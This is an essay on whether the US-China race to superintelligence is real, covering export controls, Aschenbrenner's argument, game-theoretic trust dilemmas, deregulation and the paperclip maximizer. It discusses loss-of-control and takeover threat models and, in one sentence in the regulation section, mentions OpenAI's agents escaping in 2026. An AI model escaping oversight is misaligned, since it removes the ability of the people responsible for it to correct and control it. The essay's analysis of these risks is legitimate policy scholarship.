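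The Chinese plan set targets for an industry, and American planners were worried about weapons and economic power. Neither the plan nor these worries depended on the idea of superintelligence. The US government would probably have treated AI as a contest with China even if Bostrom had never written about that idea.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, turned these worries into policy recommendations. It warned that the United States was not prepared and that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer Pentagon ties with commercial AI providers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

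Some companies had already found the rivalry with China useful. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited China in calling for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The budget request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion, and both companies won large contracts. They had a motive to cite China, but that doesn't show that they were insincere or that the Pentagon would have spent less without their urging.

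Sam Altman reportedly used a version of the argument that did involve AGI. An April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation found that in 2017 he began warning American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said OpenAI would need billions in government money to keep up. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, recounts that when officials asked for his source, Altman answered, "I've heard things." One official looked into the claim and decided it was a sales pitch. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of the Chinese project. Both articles retell the *New Yorker* investigation, so neither independently confirms it.

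Two years earlier, Altman had proposed a Manhattan Project of his own to Elon Musk, with Google as the rival. He gave the US government a reason to pay for it by making China the rival instead.

The investigation also describes what OpenAI's staff called the "countries plan". Page Hedley, the company's ethics adviser, had suggested an international body that would help governments avoid an arms race. Greg Brockman instead considered playing governments against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then the policy director, called it a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation had to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous. OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit.

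If this account is right, everyone in the discussion understood the danger of a race. Hedley wanted to prevent one, while Brockman saw that governments afraid of each other would pay more and considered using that fear.

### The chip controls of October 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. People who had studied AI risk were directly involved in this policy. Transformer cites *WIRED* reporting that traces the key work to several people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

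One of them was Jason Matheny, who had worked at the National Security Commission and researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, which published the race model. The others included Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became technology advisers at the White House. Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI a grant, funded CSET. It also funds Transformer, which discloses this in the article.

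These careers show that people who knew the warnings helped write the policy, but not that the warnings were the reason for it. Someone with Matheny's background could have supported the controls out of fear of superintelligence, Chinese weapons, or both. Transformer writes that fear of AGI partly drove the strategy of containing China, but also that key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a month after the controls. Fear of AGI may therefore better explain why the administration kept and tightened the controls than why it introduced them.

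After ChatGPT, Bostrom's vocabulary became common in Washington. Officials discussed "short timelines", meaning that AGI was imminent, "fast takeoffs", and "decisive strategic advantage". They kept Bostrom's link between a fast takeoff and a decisive lead, which many retellings lose. But Bostrom had treated a fast takeoff as one possibility among several, and the officials planned for it as the likely one. They also concluded that the United States had to stop China from reaching AGI first, while he had wanted the developers to collaborate. A January 2025 Axios report, quoted by Transformer, describes every move by Biden's team as "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

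The controls were not clearly a distorted use of the warnings. They could slow a rival and give the leader more room for safety, or they could convince the rival that it faces an enemy and must build its own chips. Among people worried about AI risk, some effective altruists celebrated the controls as a success, while others saw them as a declaration of hostility that would make an arms race more likely.

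### Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much more capable than people. After OpenAI fired him, he published *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024, a 165-page series of essays in which he predicted AGI by about 2027.

Aschenbrenner's military argument starts from the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition was roughly 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. It defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then be as decisive as the coalition's was, and if AI improves itself very quickly, a few months might be enough. Here he partly restores the condition about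 speed that his opening claim leaves out.

Aschenbrenner's argument about safety is less well known. He thinks a close race is the most dangerous situation, because neither side could slow down without risking falling behind. In its chapter on winning, Situational Awareness argues that a two-month lead leaves "no margin at all for safety". A country with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of it by delaying for six months at a critical moment, or by giving much of its computing power to alignment research.

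He considers a treaty "fanciful", at least at first. If a few months' lead brings lasting dominance, any country could gain that dominance by secretly breaking the agreement, and all the others know it. He wants the United States to make its victory certain first and then offer China a deal. The United States would share the benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

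Aschenbrenner doesn't trust AI companies to manage the danger. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, possibly through contracts like those it has with Boeing. He presents this mainly as a forecast, although he also calls it the only sane option. He thinks commercial pressure might make companies rush ahead, and that their security is so poor that China could steal whatever they build. He isn't confident that a government would manage the danger well either.

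Aschenbrenner's argument is more careful than "we must beat China". He agrees with Armstrong and colleagues about what makes a race dangerous, and his plan resembles their formula for a leader whose rival knows it is behind. His plan also sets conditions that a government could fail to meet. The leader has to keep its secrets, or it has no lead, and it has to be willing to use that lead to improve safety when needed.

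The plan is weakest when the United States is about to win. Aschenbrenner expects China to negotiate then because it can no longer catch up. But a government that expects to be powerless forever also has its strongest reason to attack American data centres. He acknowledges in a note that all sides would have a big incentive to disable enemy computing clusters, but he hopes that a large lead and a generous offer would prevent such attacks. Critics add that an American project could provoke the Chinese effort it was meant to defeat.

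Aschenbrenner also stood to profit if companies and governments spent as much on AI as he recommended. Lawfare reported in 2024 that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. Transformer reports that the fund later managed more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. But people often invest in what they believe, and the fund isn't evidence that his argument is wrong. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes his writing as convincing and grave, but says it is quite possible that he was mistaken.

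Dario Amodei published a similar plan the same year. In his "entente strategy", allied democracies would build powerful AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became more democratic. He credited the idea to a draft from RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded. His acknowledgment is one of the few records of how the idea spread.

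### A "Manhattan Project-like program"

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took the idea much further. Its *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the Commission's 32 recommendations. The Commission also asked for multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the Pentagon to make the project a national priority.

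The Commission's proposal had no plan for controlling what the project built. That omits Bostrom's main qualification and reverses his advice about racing. It also omits much of Aschenbrenner's argument, in which the lead was supposed to allow time for safety work. If the Commission took the idea from him, it distorted his argument after he had already distorted Bostrom's.

It is unclear whether the Commission took the idea from Aschenbrenner. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a project might work, reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and that Aschenbrenner brought it to a wider public. He had predicted that officials would start asking whether they needed "an AGI Manhattan Project" around 2026 or 2027, but the Commission published its recommendation about two years earlier, five months after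 his essay.

The timing and the shared phrase make his influence plausible but don't prove it. Altman had reportedly used the same phrase with intelligence officials in 2017. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, advised the chief executive of Palantir, which had its own reasons to want a large government programme. The Commission also gave so little of its reasoning that it is hard to trace. Its nearly 800-page report mentions AGI only in the passages that recommend racing to build it. Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the report contains no evidence for that.

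By then, defence writers were combining the two fears. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" to help the "Free World" win the race to AGI and avert the existential risks the winner would still face, including loss of control.

### Winning without AGI

The day after Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Trump had already revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. It calls for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws, and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon.

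Many of the people behind this policy did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". That is a contest for customers, in which a lead of a few months does not decide the outcome and the winner gets a large market share that it can later lose.

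A race for customers can require the opposite policy from a race to AGI. Selling China the best chips is reckless if the first country to build AGI will dominate the world, but refusing to sell them may be a mistake if the goal is for everyone to depend on American technology. Anthropic and Nvidia, which makes the chips, could both say they wanted America to win the race. But Anthropic argued for stricter export controls, while Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said America wins by sharing its technology.

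The warnings about superintelligence therefore explain little about the Action Plan. Its supporters had commercial and military reasons to back it, and some rejected the premise that Bostrom and Aschenbrenner shared. The links between companies and the administration are much better documented. Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's main AI officials, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Sacks had invested in several AI companies. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the plan and used it to justify every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. These records show who had access and what they asked for, but the administration already disliked regulation and may not have needed persuading.

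In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research with AI. His order compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but the Commission had wanted a project to acquire AGI.

In January 2026, a directive from Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, came closer to the 2013 model's trade of safety for speed. It told his department that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of "imperfect alignment". If he meant alignment as AI researchers use the word, he knew about the danger and had decided to accept more of it in return for speed. Armstrong and colleagues had predicted that rivals would make that choice, and described it to help people avoid it. But Hegseth was mostly concerned with how fast the military adopts AI, which is different from racing to build the first superintelligence.

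### The race as an argument against regulation

The race framing has been put to practical use most directly in fights over regulation. Abiri (2025) calls this pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. A government that accepts it believes that every extra month of speed helps national security more than any reduction in risk from oversight would, so it puts off regulation until it has won the race.

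In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the ban did not become law. Its supporters said America would lose the race without it. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" without European-style rules.

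Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the firm, has written that the greatest risk of AI is that China "wins global dominance". He also dismisses the idea that AI will kill everyone, so he seems to think the disaster is very unlikely, not that it would be better than a Chinese victory. A team that did prefer disaster to a rival's victory would have an enmity above 1 in the 2013 model, a case that Armstrong and colleagues left out.

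Abiri includes Anthropic among the companies that use the argument. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that a pause would hand power to adversaries with different values. In its advice on the Action Plan, Anthropic supported strengthening America's "dominance" and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment. But it also asked the government to build up its ability to test powerful models. Because a company can want to beat China and still want some rules, its use of the race argument is a poor guide to what it will support.

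China has made a similar but smaller trade. When it issued its rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a licensing requirement from the draft but kept its strict controls on content. Abiri admits that Chinese officials' motives are harder to establish because they deliberate in private.

Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation causes serious delay, and the security gained by being first outweighs the new dangers of moving fast. He thinks all three assumptions are false. Against the first, he points out that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in a popular ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing capacity for AI as China.

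Aschenbrenner's answer is that if a takeoff is fast enough, the leader needs to be ahead by only a few months at the right time. The shrinking gap would then be a reason to protect American secrets, but not to abolish safety rules. Aschenbrenner rejects ordinary regulation because he thinks it is too slow and weak for superintelligence, and he wants the government to take control. Companies that cite China to avoid oversight are asking for something that neither he nor Bostrom recommended.

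Abiri's second objection is that regulation may not slow companies down much. Clear rules can reduce uncertainty, and he notes that environmental standards pushed carmakers towards new technology. Most of the research he draws on is about environmental regulation, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. Altman gave more direct evidence in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he said he suspected that AI companies would now be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". If he is right, a rule requiring this safety work would delay a careful company only a little, since the company would have to do most of the work before a release anyway.

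## Was the AI race with China real, and can believing in it make it so?

Americans who talk about an AI race with China may mean that China is trying to build superintelligence, that Chinese companies compete with American ones across AI, or that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will dominate permanently. The case for a Manhattan Project to build AGI relies on all three. The strong evidence that the companies compete makes it easy to assume the other two.

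### Does China want to build superintelligence?

The Chinese government's main AI policy, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, is about using the technology and does not mention AGI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government wants AI in 90% of the economy by 2030. In The Wire China in 2025, the researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported that most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, or that current methods were enough to reach it. The two researchers saw no sign of a large state project to build it. The government was trying to get computing power to small and medium firms as well as large ones, whereas a Manhattan Project for AGI would concentrate it.

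The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, does mention AGI: the government undertakes to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that this takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* describes it as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, and interprets "explore" as a sign that Beijing is not yet convinced that current methods are the only route.

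The newsletter article *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* warns that the Chinese phrase does not necessarily have the same connotations as "AGI" in American usage. A commenter on the forum post prefers the translation "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and says that Chinese plans have used the phrase since 2017. An AI that can do many kinds of work is a much more modest goal than one that outperforms people at nearly all of them.

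China may have plans that it does not publish, but its choices about chips also look unlike those of a country racing to build AGI. The United States loosened its export controls to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, but Beijing reportedly rejected the chips at first to protect its own chip industry. Officials who expected AGI to settle the balance of power within a few years would probably have taken them.

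In 2024, the US-China Commission published a report recommending a race to AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the report's lack of evidence the same day in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete. He noticed that the report refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and describes the company OpenAI as a "closed model". The report also defines AGI in one sentence both as AI that is as good as people and as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task.

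Lovely then went back to China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of the industry, which he put at about $190 billion in today's money. Forecasters were by then expecting a world market of $827 billion in 2030. A government that expected AGI to transform the economy would presumably have set a higher target.

The mistakes show that the Commission was careless, but it could get a product's name wrong and still be right about China. The 2017 plan is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted seven years later. Lovely claimed only that the Commission had not shown that China was racing, not that it wasn't. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who had told Reuters that China was racing, did not answer Lovely's request for comment.

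The pseudonymous writer Gwern supported Lovely in a long reply, citing Steve Hsu, who had found no interest in an AI arms race among the Chinese officials, investors and researchers he had met. They felt a "quiet confidence" that China could let the Americans go first, catch up within a few years, and make more money from the results. This evidence is second-hand and dates from 2024, but Hsu had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science, so he had no obvious reason to play down its ambitions.

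Some Chinese companies want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that it was his company's goal, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke of going beyond AGI to superintelligence. By late 2026 the leaders of other companies were talking openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that most of these companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

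In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose aims differ from what people expect and that might endanger humanity. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, knew of no stronger warning about existential risk in such an authoritative publication. The journal did not call for slowing down. OpenAI's founders feared superintelligence before they tried to build it, so the Party's fear does not guarantee that it will hold back.

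### How close are Chinese companies?

Chinese companies' models are not far behind American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model and the best that anyone could download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. VandeHei reports that most experts put China about half a year behind America's most advanced AI. American labs have stronger models that they have not released, so comparing public models probably understates their lead.

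China is much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chinese companies stay so close to American ones with so little computing power partly because copying takes less of it than discovery. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models and trained their own models on the answers. The shortage of chips has also pushed Chinese companies to make their models efficient. In *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, the Chinese commentator Zhou Li (2026) writes that the leading Chinese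 models cost a fraction as much to use as comparable closed American ones.

Computing power may matter more from now on. If AI does most of the research, a company with many times the computing power can run many times as many AI researchers, and copying the previous generation of models may no longer be enough to keep up. But China has an advantage in electricity, which AI companies also need. VandeHei cites an estimate that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years.

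The competition is also military. According to Janes, China's Five-Year Plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, including AI and autonomous systems. American defence planners therefore have reason to worry about Chinese AI even if nobody in Beijing wants superintelligence.

### Would the first to build it win for good?

Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no finish line. The space race had a clear end in the Moon landing, but after a country builds better AI than its rival, the rival will still be building. To win permanently, the country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into lasting submission. American politicians who promise to win the race rarely say they mean any of these.

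In 2024, Gwern had put the same problem to advocates of racing. If the United States built AGI a year before China, it could spend the year sabotaging Chinese computers, ask the United Nations to ban rival systems, sell China access, or simply enjoy the economic growth. Someone who cannot say which she would choose does not yet have a reason to want to win.

A lead may not last a year. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. But competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

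Some technological leads last for decades. A few companies and countries have kept theirs in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which chipmakers use for the most advanced chips. These technologies depend on enormous factories and on skills that nobody can learn from a paper. Arbel and Tokson think advances in AI spread much more easily. But AI runs on chips made with that lithography, and Epoch's estimate suggests that this part of the American lead has held.

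Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to think a lead could become permanent, but the argument depends on how capability grows. Suppose two countries are level when one country's AI begins to improve itself, and the other country's AI begins three months later. If capability doubles every month in both countries once self-improvement starts, the leader will be eight times as capable when its rival begins, and it will stay eight times as capable and three months ahead.

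Now suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The leader's first doubling takes a month, its second two weeks, and its third one week. It could complete any number of doublings in about two months, before its rival had started. No real system could continue like this forever, but a few months might be enough.

Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. They wrote in May 2026, before Amodei reported that AI's help with research had sped up AI progress. His report makes a lasting lead somewhat more plausible, although progress can speed up without continuing to get faster.

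Even a very large lead in AI might not let a country defeat a nuclear-armed rival. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a country with AGI could not count on destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. The rival could use decoys and keep its systems off networks, and the attacker could never test its plan in realistic conditions. Karl Mueller, also a contributor, writes that a country might attack simply because it believes its rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it.

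### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive. They argue that a race would then be too dangerous to be worth running:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, which means that it can overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
2. States know this, act rationally, and care most about their own survival.
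3. A rival therefore has reason to attack the project, or steal from it, before it succeeds.
4. Only a very rapid jump in ability would give such an advantage, and a rapid jump is when people are most likely to lose control.
5. Even if the system obeys, the few people who control it could overpower their own country's institutions.
6. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

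Advocates of racing already accept the first two statements, the argument's premises. They might deny the third by saying that a rival doesn't understand the danger, doesn't know about the project, or expects to win, and so would not attack. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival who doesn't understand the danger isn't racing, that nobody could hide such a large project, and that a rival who expects to win must be so close behind that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

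They conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but in a trust dilemma a state should race only if it expects its rival to race. In their example, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state believes that its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth

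2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p.

Holding back is better if p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. Verification could therefore be quite poor and still be good enough.

This result depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If it were worth 9, a state would have to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race however much it trusted its rival, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. A government that is sure it can control superintelligence, and sure of its own good intentions, might value winning that highly. Katzke and Futerman rule out this possibility by assuming that states mainly want security. That assumption fits poorly with a government that seeks "global dominance" in AI, or with President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote.

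A state that wants only to survive may still build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. The example leaves out the danger of war. If building also carried a separate 15% chance of a ruinous war, the total risk of building would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%, which is higher than the 20% risk of holding back. Holding back would also be safer if an agreement reduced the chance of China building it to 5%.

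Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement is possible because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that other countries could see. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, are more doubtful about arms control for AI in general, because military and civilian systems can look identical and inspectors would have to see many secrets. A treaty limited to the largest training projects would avoid much of this problem. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so inspecting the largest data centres may work only for a time.

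### Can talk of a race start one?

In a trust dilemma, a state's choice depends on what it believes its rival will do. Suppose China is not racing and its leaders think the United States will probably hold back. American officials then announce that they intend to win the race. China's leaders become less confident in American restraint, and if their confidence falls far enough, they begin to race, which gives the American officials evidence of Chinese racing that they lacked when they made the announcement.

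This is an example of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in the same way. Arbel and Tokson call belief in the race a possible "hyperstition", a belief that comes true through the actions it inspires. This can happen without either side lying or behaving foolishly, and it happens more easily the more a state would gain by racing alone. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, China's confidence would have to fall below 11%, but only below 50% if racing alone were worth 9.

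Chinese officials and commentators have noticed what Americans say and do about AI. Xinhua's *Let AI Continually Improve the Well-Being of All Humanity* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should not be one country's "solo". Qiushi's *Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026) calls on countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one's own security above that of others. The description fits American policy, though the article does not name the United States. Zhou is more direct, describing the American Stargate data-centre project as an attempt to consolidate a competitive advantage.

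China answers these complaints by proposing international rules that it would help write. The complaints do not show that anyone in Beijing has decided to race to superintelligence because of American speeches.

There is better evidence that China reacted to the chip controls. In the Five-Year Plan, China's leaders call for "extraordinary measures" to make the country technologically self-reliant. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that this is the first such plan since the United States and its partners restricted exports of advanced chips, but also that China's high-tech ambitions go back decades. The controls therefore probably strengthened an existing policy.

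Companies may react to each other faster than governments do. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to close the gap as Anthropic said its Mythos model was getting closer to recursive self-improvement. These developers would have wanted to match a leading competitor even if no politician had mentioned a race.

The warnings also reach Chinese readers. In September 2026 the newspaper *Global Times* reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Axios had published the story two days earlier. Cowhig (2026) translated the *Global Times* article in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

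So far, talk of a race has not made cooperation impossible. On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's account of the meeting gives little further detail, so it is too early to know whether the agreement will restrain anyone.

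### The case for seeking a lead

An American can accept that China is not racing to superintelligence and still want the United States to stay well ahead. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears people say America cannot slow down unless China does, and that China won't, and that these people tend to add that they are not experts on China. But their argument does not require Beijing to have any particular plan. If American companies paused for six months, a Chinese company three months behind might overtake them just by carrying on.

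A larger American lead would allow a longer pause, and stricter chip controls might enlarge that lead without requiring any American company to drop its precautions. Who is ahead also matters, because a government with superintelligence might be able to make its rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues consider Aschenbrenner's fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, but add that an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home.

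This seems the best argument for a lead, but it conflicts with the evidence on copying. If Chinese companies stay close partly by learning from American models, they would probably slow down when those models stopped improving. The pause would then be safer than the three-month gap suggests.

Sarah Kreps argues instead that moving quickly and openly to AGI could reduce the risk of war. She thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when states have to guess at each other's abilities and may guess wrongly. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, while Rendall and colleagues expect racing to make both sides more secretive.

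Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could lose a race it had provoked, start a war, or lose control of the AI. They think a lead helps only if a government uses it to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. They would prefer that countries share safety research, since no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization.

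### The German bomb and the missile gap

Americans have misjudged rivals before. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, but in late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The project continued, and almost all of its scientists stayed. Gwern argues that its leaders should have asked then what they would do once they had the weapon, since other countries were bound to want one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with help from spies at Los Alamos.

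In the late 1950s, officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency. According to Obsolete, new intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. The American build-up went ahead anyway, and by about 1970 each side had more than a thousand. The Soviet Union had other reasons to build, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis, so the false alarm explains only part of the growth in missiles.

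Both cases suggest that a programme can continue after the fear that justified it has gone. In both, though, Americans overestimated what their rival could do, whereas Chinese AI companies really are close behind, as anyone can check by downloading their models. The more likely mistake this time is about what the Chinese government wants.

The technologies differ too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that scholars tend to agree that the competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has uses across the economy. The Allies rushed to build a bomb because they feared Germany, but American and Chinese companies would keep building AI for their customers even if both governments stopped fearing each other.

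One lesson from nuclear history does seem to apply to Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and offer China a deal afterwards. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control while it was still the only country with the bomb, and the Soviet Union refused. A study that Hatz reviews concludes that Soviet leaders saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that China could see a similar offer about AI the same way.

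A mistake about AI would also be harder to correct. Reconnaissance satellites helped to end the belief in a missile gap because analysts could count launch sites. Satellite images can also show a data centre, but not how good its algorithms are or whether its owners are trying to build superintelligence.

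## What is lost when arguments about AI risk become slogans?

An official can promise to win the AI race without saying which race she means. People who warn about AI also use slogans, and these too can leave out what listeners need to know to act sensibly.

### The paperclip maximizer

The best-known example in the field is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) used it to show that AI need not have human motives. He imagined a machine with a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, that would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he used it to show what could happen if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals: it turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

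Yudkowsky wrote about the same kind of machine on a mailing list in March 2003. He argued that it seems stupid to people only because they judge it by human values. His formal definition, on LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* page, is an agent that always chooses the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. The definition does not specify how the agent got this goal.

In the popular version, a paperclip factory tells its AI to make paperclips, and the AI follows the instruction to a harmful extreme. Researchers call this mistake, in which people give an AI the wrong goal, a failure of outer alignment. In a failure of inner alignment, by contrast, people train an AI towards one goal and it ends up with another that nobody chose.

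Yudkowsky has since said that he meant the example to be about inner alignment. Researchers might train an AI to do something sensible, and it might end up valuing a tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip. LessWrong and its sister site therefore renamed their main reference page, which is now Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. A historical note on the page explains the misreading. The new name does not suggest the factory story, because nobody would order a factory to make molecular squiggles.

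The difference changes what a sensible reader would do. If the danger is a badly worded order, people can write better orders or build an AI with enough common sense to know when to stop. Neither helps if training can produce goals that nobody asked for or can see.

The factory version is also easy to dismiss. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that no one would build a machine designed only to make paperclips. He is surely right, but the inner alignment problem does not require anyone to build one on purpose.

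Yudkowsky's account of what he meant may be partly hindsight. His 2003 message was about whether a clever machine could have a stupid goal, not about how it might acquire one. Bostrom's paper also partly supports the popular version, since it advises people to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence "because we might get it". The edit history of the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer* shows that the note at first gave inner alignment as the original lesson. Retelling usually removes caveats, but an editor later added one here by changing the note to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" that this was the lesson.

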